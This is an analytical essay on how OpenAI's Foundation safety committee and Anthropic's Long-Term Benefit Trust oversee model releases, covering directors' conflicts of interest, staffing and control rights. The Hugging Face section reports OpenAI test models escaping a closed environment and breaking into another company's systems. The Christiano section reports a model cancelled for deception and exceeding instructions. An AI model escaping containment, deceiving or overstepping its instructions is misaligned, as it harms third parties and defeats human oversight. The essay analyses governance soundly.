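Little of that is cash. The Chronicle of Philanthropy's *Why the $130 Billion OpenAI Foundation Has Other Nonprofits on Edge* (2026) notes that the Foundation is legally a public charity, not a private foundation, so it does not have to pay out 5% of its assets each year. The Foundation has pledged $25 billion for health and "AI resilience", without a public timetable. In March 2026 it said it planned to spend at least $1 billion over the following year.

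If the committee held back a model for three months and investors responded by valuing OpenAI 1% lower, the Foundation would lose about $1.9 billion on paper, nearly twice its planned grants for the year. But the grants would hardly change. The planned $1 billion is only about 0.5% of the Foundation's stake, and if it kept spending in that proportion, it would cut its grants by $10 million. With no required payout, it could also wait for the price to recover before selling shares.

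But if a long halt let a competitor take the lead and cost OpenAI 30% of its value, the Foundation would lose $57 billion, more than twice what it has pledged. A fall in the share price would hurt the Foundation more if it had to sell soon afterwards. OpenAI plans to sell shares to the public in 2027 or sooner, so a halt in the next year or so could be unusually expensive. The committee's members must ignore these financial risks, but some of the pledged money is meant to protect people from AI, so a director could tell herself that releasing a model helps pay for safety.

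The Foundation's warrant for further shares may be a worse influence. It pays only if the share price rises tenfold, which would make OpenAI worth about $5 trillion, based on the price when the restructuring closed and ignoring new shares. A gamble that might produce enormous growth therefore raises the warrant's value, even if the gamble would probably fail. In 2025, Not For Private Gain raised the concern that the warrant would make the Foundation favour speed over caution and bias the committee's decisions about releases.

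OpenAI sees the link as an advantage. Bret Taylor, who chairs both boards, wrote that the Foundation's stake will be worth more as the company succeeds, and that the Foundation will spend the money on philanthropy. That is a good reason to give a charity shares, but it doesn't explain why the same charity should decide when the company must forgo revenue. A coalition called Eyes on OpenAI wants the Foundation to diversify its investments in case AI valuations collapse. Diversifying would also reduce the committee's conflict of interest. The Foundation could sell much of its ordinary stock without losing control, because its right to appoint directors comes from the special shares.

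### What the committee has done

When the restructuring closed, critics could say that the nonprofit had never visibly restrained the business. Robert Weissman of the consumer group Public Citizen told The Philadelphia Inquirer (2025) that the nonprofit's control was therefore "illusory".

Kolter gave some contrary evidence in May 2026, when he testified at the trial of Musk's lawsuit. Not For Private Gain, citing the transcript, reports that he said the committee had twice "formally requested a delay of models", and that on many other occasions its requests for information before a final review had ended up delaying a model. He said there had been no pushback.

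Kolter's testimony that the committee asked for delays is the best public evidence that it does anything. He testified under oath, but he was defending his own record in a trial where OpenAI benefited from showing that the nonprofit took its job seriously. Not For Private Gain counts OpenAI as compliant on the power to halt releases, but without information on when or why the committee asked for the delays. A two-day delay to finish a test would be much weaker evidence than a two-month delay.

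The informal delays may be more important than the formal ones. If a model has to wait while the committee asks for data, managers who want to release it have a reason to provide the data quickly. In 2023, by contrast, the directors had to build their case in secret from one executive's screenshots. The committee can ask questions with little effort, which makes an overseer without shares more likely to investigate in the earlier numerical example.

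The lack of pushback is harder to interpret. Management may accept the committee's authority, or the committee may have asked only for minor concessions. Employees and investors have no reason to threaten to leave over short delays, the way they did after Altman's dismissal. Nobody knows whether the committee could keep a valuable model off the market for a year.

### The Hugging Face incident

A release is also a late point to intervene. In July 2026, models that OpenAI was testing internally escaped a closed test environment and broke into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models and data. OpenAI took about a week to realise that its models were responsible, by which time Hugging Face had made the attack public.

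OpenAI staff had seen warning signs, according to Not For Private Gain. In late June they connected suspicious activity with the tests, but advised that stopping them "was not required". After AI agents crashed an internal server on 4 July, the company fixed the fault and resumed testing three days later. Not For Private Gain asks whether people considering only the mission would have made these decisions. The question is fair, but the decisions could equally reflect ordinary misjudgement, since staff had not understood the significance of some of what they saw.

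OpenAI told Fortune (2026) that it was reviewing the incident with outside advisers and "with oversight from our Safety and Security Committee". OpenAI published a technical report in August. It is unknown what the committee did before the attack, or whether anyone had told it about the earlier warnings. In September, *OpenAI додає до своєї ради директорів відомого борця зі штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of a TechCrunch report, noted that Kolter had not commented publicly on OpenAI's recent safety incidents.

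On paper, the committee could have intervened, because its authority covers model development as well as deployment. But the delays Kolter described all involved models being prepared for release, a stage at which somebody has to consult the committee. Nobody has to consult it about whether to continue an internal test. If the committee never heard about the warnings, it made no difference whether its members owned shares.

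### Staff and fellow directors

To learn about such things early, the committee, which consists of part-time directors, would need its own staff inside the company. Not For Private Gain found no public evidence that the Foundation has staff dedicated to overseeing OpenAI. The Foundation made its first full-time hires in March 2026, mostly to give away money and run its operations, and in September it still had no chief executive. At the trial, Taylor called the Foundation a "grantmaking organization" and described the company as the part of OpenAI that "ensures safety".

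This doesn't prove that the committee works without help, because the agreement with California allows it to borrow company employees. But those employees depend on the company for their careers and may well own its shares, so they could bring back the conflict of interest that overseers without a financial stake are supposed to avoid. The committee also has a lot to cover. Kolter told the Associated Press that it deals with "the entire swath of safety and security issues", from weapons of mass destruction to chatbots that damage people's mental health (Fortune, 2025).

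The Foundation's board could settle the matter, since it makes the final decision on how much help the company must provide. But most of its members also sit on the company's board. The table lists the Foundation's directors as of its latest appointment, with the commercial ties that Not For Private Gain identified before that appointment.

| Foundation director | Also on the company's board? | Commercial ties to OpenAI or its market |
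|---|---|---|
| Bret Taylor (chair) | Yes | Runs Sierra, which builds chatbots with OpenAI's models |
| Sam Altman | Yes | Runs OpenAI; invests in its partners and suppliers |
| Adam D'Angelo | Yes | Runs Quora, whose Poe platform is a major customer |
| Adebayo Ogunlesi | Yes | His firm is a partner in a $30 billion fund for AI data centres |
| David Vélez | Yes | Runs Nubank, a customer |
| Robin Vince | Yes | Runs BNY, a customer |
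| Sue Desmond-Hellmann, Paul Nakasone, Nicole Seligman | Yes | None listed |
| Zico Kolter | No | None listed |
| Paul Christiano | No | Joined after the assessment |

Vélez and Vince joined both boards in July 2026. Their banks buy from OpenAI, so neither director obviously gains when OpenAI's share price rises. A customer might want safer products, but it can also want new models early and on good terms, and prefer to avoid conflict with its supplier. It is easier to judge the ties of directors who sell to OpenAI or own shares in firms that do. *OpenAI Report Card*, a critical review from October 2026, points to a $20 billion contract between OpenAI and the chipmaker Cerebras, in which D'Angelo holds shares.

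OpenAI says it shares directors between the boards "to avoid fragmented governance". On safety decisions, these directors have the same duty on both boards, but on other matters the company's directors may weigh investors' returns. The overlap would therefore matter less if everyone agreed which decisions concern safety. OpenAI has not published how it distinguishes them, so the shared directors may be deciding for themselves when they can consider returns.

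The committee's other source of information is OpenAI's safety staff, which has also shown signs of trouble. *OpenAI preparedness team* (Constantin, 2026) describes a Financial Times report that in July OpenAI disbanded the team that assessed catastrophic risks. OpenAI disputes this and says the team still exists.

In October, three dismissed safety researchers wrote directly to the committee and two other OpenAI bodies. Korbak, Wang and Balesni warned in *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own* that their firing had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns or work with outside experts. Two of them had helped investigate the Hugging Face incident. The researchers deny leaking to the press or breaking the company's norms, though they have an obvious interest in doing so. Even if OpenAI had good grounds to dismiss them, employees who are unsure what they are allowed to do may stop telling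 directors their concerns. OpenAI has since begun placing outside assessors inside the company, as its *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes, and they may partly fill the gap.

Encouragingly for the committee, the letter mentions that 394 OpenAI employees signed a petition called Pacing the Frontier. In 2023 almost the whole staff sided against the directors. If the committee ever orders a long halt, several hundred employees might support it, many of them presumably shareholders.

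### Paul Christiano and GPT-6.1 Astra

On 9 September 2026 the OpenAI Foundation announced that Paul Christiano would join its board and the committee. His appointment came after Not For Private Gain completed its assessment, and it addresses two of the complaints. Few people are better able to judge whether a safety test shows what a company claims. From 2017 to 2021 Christiano led OpenAI's research on alignment, the problem of making AI systems do what people intend, and he helped develop a standard method of training models from human feedback. He later founded the Alignment Research Center, a nonprofit, and evaluated advanced models for the US government.

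He also seems unlikely to neglect the job for lack of a financial reward. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) estimated the risk of a catastrophic and irreversible loss of control over AI at 4% within a year and 15% within three years, while warning that these estimates were subjective. He wrote that the industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk to an acceptable level. In the numerical example, he would care enough about preventing the harm, and think it likely enough, to find investigating worthwhile without owning any shares.

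His independence is less certain than his motivation. He used to work with some of the people he now oversees, and neither he nor the Foundation said when announcing the appointment whether he kept any equity from those years. He is also staying on as a government adviser. To avoid a conflict of interest in that role, he will recuse himself from everything concerning OpenAI and from all model evaluations, so the government loses some of his help as the committee gains it.

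Christiano attends the company's board only as a non-voting observer, which satisfies the requirement for a second director who serves the Foundation alone. *OpenAI Report Card* calls this the bare minimum and criticizes it for coming only six weeks before the deadline. The timing seems a weak objection, but the broader point is supported by the fact that nine of the Foundation's eleven directors still serve on both boards. They can outvote Kolter and Christiano on the committee's staffing and its other members.

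Nineteen days after the appointment, news broke that OpenAI had dropped the planned October launch of its GPT-6.1 Astra model. The company confirmed this, according to Geo News' *OpenAI scraps planned October launch of GPT-6.1 Astra over safety concerns* (2026). Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly in alignment tests. It was more prone to deception than earlier models and more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task.

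There is no public sign that the committee ordered OpenAI to scrap Astra 6.1. Management gave the company's explanation, and Kolter had testified four months earlier, so this cannot be one of the two formal delays he described. Jackson (2026), in *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*, calls the decision "seemingly unilateral" and argues that a private company should not be the one to make it.

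The decision is at least evidence that people with a financial interest in a release will sometimes cancel it. They may also have had selfish reasons, since another incident so soon after Hugging Face could have been ruinous, or they may have expected the committee to refuse. A veto can deter managers from submitting a model they expect to be rejected, but outsiders can't distinguish this from a veto that has no effect.

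### The first mission report

Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers "by externally verifiable behavior and results". So far the committee has given outsiders little to verify, and its formal delays became public only because Musk sued.

The agreement with California offers a remedy by requiring the company to publish a report on its progress toward the mission at least once a year. The coalition Not For Private Gain expected the first report around late October 2026 and asked OpenAI to disclose when the committee had used its powers, what staff and money it had, and how it had learned of safety incidents. As of early December, OpenAI does not appear to have published the report or answered the coalition's assessment point by point.

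The attorneys general do not have to wait for it. They can ask OpenAI's leaders the same questions at their regular meetings, and California is already investigating the Hugging Face incident. But the agreement does not require anyone to publish what OpenAI tells the attorneys general.

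## Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust

The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT) cannot own shares in the company. Their lack of a financial stake could improve decisions about model releases, but they influence those decisions only indirectly. They elect four of the company's seven directors, and those directors oversee the managers who decide what to release. OpenAI's safety committee, by contrast, can halt a release itself.

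### Who chooses whom

The trust holds one share of Class T stock, which pays nothing and has no vote on ordinary shareholder business. The share lets the trustees elect and remove the "Class T directors", who hold a majority of the board's seats. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), which the company filed in October before selling shares to the public, describes the trustees as "financially disinterested".

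Shareholders elect the other three directors. Zinner (2026) explains in *Anthropic After the IPO* that the seven co-founders hold 50.1% of that vote through a single special share, so they can fill all three seats by themselves.

| Group | Formal power | Financial stake |
|---|---|---|
| Trustees | Elect and remove four directors (Class T) | May not hold shares directly |
| Directors elected by the trust | Four of the seven board votes | The trustees' ban does not cover them |
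| Co-founders | 50.1% of the general vote (Class F) | Large shareholdings |
| Other employees | Votes on a few matters (Class E) | None through Class E, but staff may own ordinary shares |
| Holders of ordinary shares, including the public | 49.9% of the general vote (Class A) | Their shares |
| Amazon, Google and other business partners | No general vote (Class N) | 14.6% of the stock for Amazon, 13.4% for Google |

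Anthropic's descriptions of the trust say that only the trustees must have no financial stake in the company. *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the contracts Anthropic filed with its S-1 include equity plans and an agreement on directors' pay. The directors the trust appoints may therefore well receive shares.

Suppose a director elected by the trust owns $2 million of Anthropic stock and expects delaying a release to lower the share price by 5%. Voting for the delay would cost her $100,000 on paper. That loss might influence a retired official, but it would hardly matter to Reed Hastings, the billionaire co-founder of Netflix, whom the trust elected.

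The trustees who can remove a director gain nothing from a higher share price, so she doesn't have to please investors to keep her seat, even if she owns shares herself. But the director, rather than the trustees, sees the test results and votes on them. The trustees can replace her if she votes badly, but the company may already have released the model by then.

### What the ban on shares leaves out

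*Anthropic's dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) reports that trustees are barred from holding Anthropic stock directly. Now that Anthropic trades on Nasdaq, a trustee's pension may come to include some of its shares through an index fund. This hardly matters, because if Anthropic made up 2% of a $1 million pension, a 10% fall in its share price would cost the trustee $2,000.

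A more serious gap is that trustees can leave to work for Anthropic. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic adds Harvard astrophysicist Chris Stubbs to the trust*, reports that Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former California Supreme Court justice, left the trust in August 2026 to become the company's first chief global affairs officer. There is no evidence that he was lenient as a trustee because he hoped for the job. But the remaining trustees now know that such jobs exist, and the ban on equity applies only while they serve. A simple remedy would be to bar trustees from joining the company for a few years after they leave the trust.

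Some trustees also run organisations that need money. Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, leads the Clinton Health Access Initiative, and Richard Fontaine leads the Center for a New American Security, a think tank. In October Anthropic announced it would put 5% of its shares into a Public Benefit Fund, which will donate to philanthropic organisations. Those shares would be worth $75 billion at the $1.5 trillion valuation that investors expected, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a Reuters report. The fund is separate from the trust, but a trustee who hoped for a grant for their organisation would have an institutional stake in Anthropic's share price, much as the OpenAI Foundation's directors have in OpenAI's. Trustees could avoid this conflict by promising that their organisations will not apply for grants.

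### How the trustees could stop a release

Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a German version of a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes the trust as able to block important decisions. Other accounts suggest it would have to do this through its directors. In 2023 Anthropic promised the trustees notice of actions that could significantly alter the company, but it expected the board to make "the decisions of consequence". *Anthropic's corporate structure* (2026), by the pseudonymous LessWrong writer loops, gives examples of such actions from the company's pre-IPO charter. Anthropic had to notify the trust before transferring a sufficiently capable model to someone else or before a majority of its shares changed hands.

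If the trustees learned that Anthropic was about to release a model they considered unsafe, they could advise the board and the managers against it, which is part of their role. If the managers persisted, the trustees would need all four of their directors to vote together, because with one defection they would lose 3–4. They can remove a director who disagrees, but Zinner reports that one of the four seats has an additional approval requirement. Without that approval, the trustees could count on only three of the seven seats. Any new director would also need time to learn the facts, and management might not wait.

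Replacing directors works better against slow problems than sudden ones. Anthropic expected the trustees to stay out of daily business and focus on long-term matters, such as whether its leaders have good reasons to test models carefully instead of racing to market. But it also gave "the potential for extreme events" as the reason for having a trust, and such an event might leave no time to replace directors.

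Directors who want to block a release would also have to consider Anthropic's suppliers, which are among the superstakeholders that the Harvard chapter on amoral drift warns about. The companies that sell Anthropic computing power also lend it money and buy its shares, and Rijo notes that some of this funding depends on Anthropic's revenue. Google, for example, can tie $30 billion of funding to revenue targets. A vote to hold back a profitable model may therefore delay the money that pays for the chips.

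The IPO eased this pressure for now. Zinner reports that Anthropic estimates it will keep about $117 billion from the share sales. About $70.7 billion of its commitments fall due in the year from 30 September 2026. Google also bought about $10 billion of stock outright, which reduced the remaining conditional funding from $20 billion to $10 billion. But Anthropic's longer-term commitments total roughly $900 billion, and it will need much more revenue to meet them. No supplier is known to have used its contract to influence a safety decision.

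### A slow start and an empty seat

The Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023) describes the original plan, under which the trust would elect one of Anthropic's five directors, then two, then three. The later steps depended on the passage of time and on how much money Anthropic had raised, and the trust was to elect a majority of the board within four years. Longterm Wiki, a reference site that uses AI models to check its entries, dates the final step to November 2024 in its entry *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust*.

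If that date is right, the trustees took about 17 months to use their full power. Trust-appointed directors became a majority only in April 2026, when Vas Narasimhan, chief executive of the drug company Novartis, joined the board. By then Anthropic had enlarged the board to seven seats and given the trust the right to fill four of them.

The majority lasted about a month. In May Jay Kreps, another of the trust's directors, resigned after two years, which loops presumes was because of a conflict of interest. That left three directors elected by the trust and three elected by shareholders. Under the charter, the chief executive breaks ties as long as he is a director and has no conflict of interest in the vote. Dario Amodei therefore had the deciding vote whenever the trust's three directors all voted against the other three. Kreps's seat was still empty on 7 October.

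During those months, Anthropic was preparing to go public. It confidentially filed a draft of its IPO documents in June, and in September, Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) reported the plan to give the founders most of the general shareholder vote. Nobody has reported a tied vote on these matters, and the trust's directors may well have supported them. But the trust exists to check management, and it left management with the casting vote while the company was redesigning who controls it.

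The trust was also short of members. It had three trustees for five positions from Cuéllar's departure in August until Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard astrophysicist, joined on 21 October. One position was still vacant when Anthropic filed its final prospectus.

A critic could see the delays in filling seats as the neglect Adam Smith would have predicted, since the trustees lose no money when a seat stays empty. But eminent people without conflicts of interest are hard to find, and Anthropic's own board, whose members did have money at stake, spent a year choosing the first trustees. The delays may only mean that the trustees have demanding jobs elsewhere. That would still be a weakness, and paying for a few full-time staff would probably do more to correct it than giving the trustees shares.

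The trustees have said little in public about their work. Anthropic's *Public Benefit Report* (2026), the first of a planned annual series, assesses the company's progress toward its mission. Anthropic chose the standards and wrote the assessment itself, but the report ends with about two pages of commentary from the trust.

### A governance body or a safety body?

Anthropic's S-1 lists AI safety first among the trustees' fields of expertise, ahead of national security, public policy and social enterprise. That order fits the original trustees better than the current ones. The first five included Paul Christiano, now on OpenAI's safety committee, and Jason Matheny, the head of the RAND Corporation, a research institute. Of the five, only Shah is still a trustee.

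His fellow trustees are distinguished in other fields. Fontaine is an expert on national security. Ben Bernanke, whose appointment Anthropic (2026) announced in July, chaired the US Federal Reserve during the 2008 financial crisis and won a Nobel Prize for research on banks. Stubbs helped discover that the universe's expansion is accelerating, and advises the US government on defence and technology as a member of JASON, an independent group of scientists. Stubbs uses AI in his research every day, but none of the four made a career in AI safety.

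Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concludes that the trust "continues to look like a good governance body, not an AI safety body." He is right about its membership, but whether that is a fault depends on what the trustees have to judge. Choosing directors requires judgement about people and institutions. Bernanke has probably had more practice at that than most alignment researchers, and Stubbs can tell strong experimental evidence from weak.

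The trustees would find it harder to decide whether their directors had made a mistake. Suppose the board approves a model after tests in which it behaved well, and a few employees warn the trust that the model had recognised it was being tested. To decide whether to replace a director, the trustees would have to judge how serious the warning was. Without a specialist among them, they would have to rely on Anthropic's managers, the employees who complained, or outside evaluators such as METR.

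The board could supply the missing expertise, and it has created a safety and risk committee. KSL lists two members as of October: Narasimhan and Chris Liddell, a former official in Donald Trump's White House. Narasimhan has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, so he knows how a company decides whether a risky product is ready. But a drug company tests its products in clinical trials under long-established rules, and an outside regulator can reject the products. AI companies agree much less on which tests are sufficient, and their directors often have to make the final decision themselves.

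Neither committee member is a specialist in AI, so the board's leading technical expert is probably Dario Amodei, whom the committee oversees. OpenAI's arrangement is better in this respect, because Zico Kolter and Christiano can challenge its managers on technical grounds. But the trustees can replace most of Anthropic's board, while Kolter and Christiano are a small minority of the OpenAI Foundation's directors.

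### Who oversees the trustees

The existing trustees elect new ones by majority vote. Trustees serve one-year terms with no limit on reappointment, so a majority can also drop a colleague by declining to renew her term. Choosing their own members protects the trustees from investors and managers who would like more pliable ones. But trustees who had become lazy or too friendly with management could also keep choosing people like themselves.

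Anthropic has some influence over these choices. Its board selected the first trustees, and the trustees still consult the company about new ones. Before making appointments, they must also notify the board's nominating and governance committee, which includes Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president and Dario Amodei's sister.

Anthropic's president sits on that committee under a Nasdaq exemption, for which the company qualifies because of the trust's power over the board, as KSL explains. Nasdaq treats a company as a "controlled company" when one person or group holds more than half the votes for its directors, and excuses it from several rules, including the one that requires independent directors to handle nominations. That rule protects small shareholders from managers who would choose their own supervisors, and Nasdaq assumes that a controlling owner can protect itself. At Anthropic, the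 controlling owner is a trust with no money at stake. The exemption is legal, and the trustees still make the final choice of their successors, but they would be more clearly independent if only directors from outside management were entitled to advance notice.

The public cannot remove a trustee, and it probably can't sue one either. Anthropic set up the trust as a purpose trust, which serves a stated purpose instead of named beneficiaries, so its founding agreement has to specify who may enforce it. *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* quotes the trust's designers as saying that the company may do so, as may groups of stockholders that have held enough shares for long enough. The trustees may have to override the interests of these same parties. Anthropic's trustees answer to fewer outsiders than the OpenAI Foundation's directors, who are accountable to two attorneys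 general.

### Who can change or end the trust

Zach Stein-Perlman wrote *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless* when outsiders knew little about the trust's rules. He worried mainly that a large enough supermajority of stockholders could change the trust, or take away its powers, without the trustees' consent. Anthropic had not said how large the supermajority had to be. If a few big investors could reach it together, they could take away the trustees' power once the trustees used it against them.

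When Anthropic announced the trust, it said it included this "failsafe" because the design was experimental and it thought it unlikely to get everything right at the first attempt. It expected the trustees, along with either the board or the other stockholders, to agree to most changes, but it wanted a way to correct mistakes even if the trustees objected. The required supermajority would rise as the trust gained power, because by then the company would have more experience and the stakes would be higher. The lawyers who helped design the trust were blunter, calling the provision "a kind of failsafe against the actions of the Voting Trustees" that protects stockholders.

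Both reasons are sensible. Trustees who choose their own successors could become incompetent or eccentric, and someone should be able to overrule them. But the people with that power could also use it against good trustees, and they will judge which trustees are good, so it matters a great deal who holds it.

The share of votes needed to change the trust without the trustees' consent has changed several times. Longterm Wiki puts it at 75% of the voting power before November 2025 and 85% after, so the share needed to block a change fell from just over 25% to just over 15%. The count left out Class T and non-voting preferred stock, which made it harder for investors with non-voting shares to take part. There was also a second route, which Longterm Wiki describes as involving majorities of the founders' stock and the preferred stock. If that route was also open without the trustees' consent,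 85% was never the real threshold, because the founders and the main investors could have acted together with far fewer votes.

By October 2026 the charter contained no such override. loops read the version Anthropic adopted in September and found that it did not let other shareholders overrule the trust. They could convert the Class T share into ordinary stock only with the trust's consent and supermajorities of several classes of shares. loops inferred that any power to dissolve the trust must be in the trust agreement, which was still secret. loops also saw signs that the trust had signed a separate, unpublished voting agreement, which might restrict its choice of directors.

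Anthropic then adopted another charter for its IPO. That charter created the founders' special share, so the old 85% figure is a poor guide to who can overrule the trust today. Mowshowitz, who read the S-1 closely, concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule it.

| Period | Who could change the trust without its consent |
|---|---|
| 2023 to November 2025 | Holders of 75% of the counted votes, or possibly the founders and preferred stockholders by majority |
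| From November 2025, while the company was private | Holders of 85% of the counted votes, or possibly the same combination of founders and preferred stockholders |
| Since the IPO in November 2026 | The founders and employees together, on Mowshowitz's reading |

The founders' share would greatly affect who could change the trust even if Anthropic had kept the 85% rule and counted that share's votes. The founders would start with 50.1% and need another 34.9% to change the trust, or about 70% of the votes that ordinary shares carry. Everyone else together would have 49.9%, so outside investors could not change the trust without the founders.

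### Employees with a vote

Employees take part through Class E stock, which Anthropic issues to staff other than the co-founders. The stock pays nothing and carries a vote only on limited matters. Before the IPO, Business Standard described it as a tie-breaker on some corporate issues. According to Rijo, employees lose it if they go to work for a competitor.

At OpenAI in 2023, employees defeated the board by threatening to leave. If Mowshowitz is right, Anthropic's employees could defeat the trustees without resigning, by voting with the founders. If the trust's directors dismissed Dario Amodei after a dispute over a dangerous model, the other founders might take his side, and employees would have to decide whether to join them. Many employees would probably own ordinary shares that could lose value in a long dispute, and they would know Amodei much better than they knew the trustees.

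The employees' vote also protects the trust, because the founders cannot remove inconvenient trustees alone if they need their staff's support. Employees might refuse, particularly if the trustees explained their reasons, as OpenAI's directors failed to do. Staff who work on safety may also understand the danger better than any trustee. But employees who resign in protest and join a rival lose their votes, so the people most worried about the company's direction may have no say when the vote is held. The strength of this protection will depend largely on how large a majority of employees the founders need.

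A trustee who expects to lose such a vote may never start the dispute, so the trust could have formal power and still give way whenever the founders feel strongly. But founders who have pledged to give away most of their equity may seldom want to overrule the trust for money. They are more likely to disagree with the trustees about what the mission requires, and a lack of financial interest does not settle that question.

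### Which worries events have answered

Several early worries about the trust have since been resolved. One was that a few large investors, perhaps Amazon and Google, could vote to abolish it. Both companies now hold Class N shares, which carry no vote on general matters. Another was that an activist investor could buy enough shares to remove the trust if it held back profits. The founders' 50.1% makes that very hard as long as they keep it.

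Secrecy is also less of a problem now. On 22 October, Bilanz still described the trust's terms as undisclosed. Four days later, Anthropic filed 33 exhibits with its S-1, and Rijo lists the trust agreement among them. Anthropic took three years to publish the rules and did so only when it wanted to sell shares to the public, but researchers can now check claims about the trust against the agreement.

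Stein-Perlman's broader charge, that the trust might be powerless in practice, remains unresolved. The trustees did eventually elect a majority of the board, so the trust does not exist only on paper. But they have never publicly removed a director or forced management to change course, so it is unclear whether they could. The founders they oversee, with help from the founders' employees, are now the people best placed to overrule them. That is probably safer than leaving the power with outside investors who care mainly about returns, but it gives the trustees little protection in a dispute with the founders.

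The balance could shift as the founders leave. Lichtenberg reports that their special voting power ends once fewer than three of them have remained in their holding company for 90 days, whereas the trust can be amended but has no end date. Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic after that. The company has also planned for someone with no commitment to the mission getting hold of the Class T share. Its directors would still have to follow the rules on its public benefit purpose, a duty Anthropic judged too weak on its own when it created the trust.

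## Chief executives and founders who give up equity

Leaders of both OpenAI and Anthropic have offered their own financial restraint as a reason to trust them. Sam Altman owns no OpenAI shares directly, and Anthropic's seven founders have promised to give away most of theirs. But while a trustee without shares has little to gain from the company's growth, a chief executive gains influence and fame from it even without shares.

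### Altman's missing shares

At a hearing in May 2023, Senator John Kennedy asked Altman how much he earned. Altman replied that he made enough for health insurance and had no equity in OpenAI. "I'm doing this because I love it," he said, according to Fox News.

The next month, Altman said he had originally gone without a stake so that most of the board would be independent of the company (Robison, 2023, *Sam Altman says he doesn't need equity in $27 billion OpenAI*). Brockman and Sutskever sat on the six-member board in November 2023, so a stake for Altman would have broken the 2019 limit. He also said he already had "enough money", and joked about taking a single share so that people would stop asking.

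His answer to the Senate left out his small indirect interest in OpenAI through Y Combinator and his legal ownership of the OpenAI Startup Fund. Rude Vulture's *Open AI CEO Claimed He was Doing It Because He loves it* treats both as evidence against him. The indirect interest is weak evidence, because he acknowledged it publicly in 2023 and called it "immaterial". The fund is stronger evidence. OpenAI said that putting the fund in his name had been the quickest way to start it and that he had no financial interest in it, and the company transferred control to someone else in 2024. Even so, a chief executive who decides which startups receive other people's money has valuable influence.

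In September 2024, news reports said that OpenAI was discussing giving Altman a stake of about 7%, then worth roughly $10 billion. He denied any such plan. The October 2025 restructuring gave him no shares, and Reuters' *OpenAI chief Altman has over $2 billion stake in companies* (2026) confirmed that in May 2026 he still held no direct equity in OpenAI. At OpenAI's latest valuation of $852 billion, a 7% stake would be worth about $60 billion, before dilution from new shares.

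Altman's colleagues kept their equity. At the trial of Musk's lawsuit, Brockman disclosed a stake of nearly $30 billion, about four times Sutskever's. There is no public sign that Altman argued for slower growth than Brockman did, though one might expect him to have done so if having no financial stake made leaders more cautious.

### The companies he does own

The same trial showed that Altman held more than $2 billion in companies that had done business with OpenAI. Musk's lawyer listed nine such holdings with their values at the end of 2025. The largest were $1.7 billion in Helion Energy, which is trying to build a fusion power plant, $633 million in the payments company Stripe, and $258 million in Retro Biosciences, which works on ageing. Altman's stake in the chipmaker Cerebras, which has a large computing contract with OpenAI, was only $3.2 million. He had already sold his shares in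 Reddit, which were worth more than $600 million when it went public in 2024.

Sam Altman's stake in Helion is the hardest case to dismiss. He testified that he owned about a third of the company, GeekWire reported. He chaired its board until March 2026, while "a huge percentage" of his time at OpenAI went on securing energy and computing power. He once said he had put all his "liquid net worth" into Helion and Retro, according to Fortune (2024).

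Altman defends himself by saying he disclosed his conflicts and recused himself from the decisions. He said he was "recused from it on both sides" when OpenAI and Helion signed a 2024 agreement on future energy supplies. OpenAI has never bought power from Helion. He testified that the board had asked him to take part in a content deal with Reddit because he knew the background, and that the board approved the final terms.

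When the lawyer asked what recusal had meant in practice, Altman said it covered "the decision to proceed and the final approval of terms", which leaves out the earlier stages. By his own account, he asked OpenAI's board in late 2022 to explore working with Helion, and he vouched for it as a good deal. When a chief executive recuses himself, many of the people still working on the deal report to him, whereas an ordinary director who does so leaves it to people of equal rank.

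For example, a letter from the House Oversight Committee (2026), citing the *Wall Street Journal*, describes a proposal by Altman that OpenAI invest about $500 million in Helion at a valuation of roughly $35 billion, more than six times the previous figure. Some employees reportedly avoided the online channel set up to discuss the idea because they feared their words might end up in court. If Altman owned about 31% of Helion, the new valuation would have added some $9 billion to his wealth on paper. The committee requests information in the letter and makes no finding of wrongdoing.

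OpenAI does not appear to have made that investment. Altman dropped the idea after internal protests, according to 新智元's *奥特曼私人提款机曝光，OpenAI埋6650亿暗雷* (2026), a sensational Chinese account that draws on the *Journal*'s reporting. Thrive Capital, an OpenAI investor, then invested in Helion in June at a valuation of $15.5 billion, which made Altman's stake worth about $4.1 billion.

Owning OpenAI shares would not necessarily have made Altman more careful with its money. Suppose OpenAI overpaid Helion by $100 million. With 31% of Helion, Altman would gain about $31 million, and without OpenAI shares he would bear none of the loss. If he owned 7% of OpenAI, he would lose $7 million and still come out about $24 million ahead. The effective remedy would be for him to sell his Helion shares or to stay out of OpenAI's dealings with Helion from the beginning.

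These holdings also give him a financial interest in how fast AI develops. Helion needs customers who want large amounts of electricity, and it has agreed to supply Microsoft as well. A general slowdown in building data centres could cost Altman money even though he has no stake in OpenAI's share price.

### What the Anthropic founders have promised

Anthropic's founders have instead kept their shares for now, but each has pledged 80% of their personal equity to philanthropic causes, according to the S-1 filing. Dario Amodei had set out the pledge in a January 2026 essay, which warned of "a level of wealth concentration that will break society", as Sataua (2026) noted in *Anthropic's founders' 80% giving pledge could be worth nearly $80 billion*.

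The founders' pledges are not legally binding. *'Voluntary, revocable'* (Canelakes, 2026) quotes the filing's description of them as "voluntary, revocable expressions" of intent. The founders have not decided when they will give, how much at a time, or to whom. A founder who backed out would be publicly embarrassed, but nobody could use the pledge to sue for the money.

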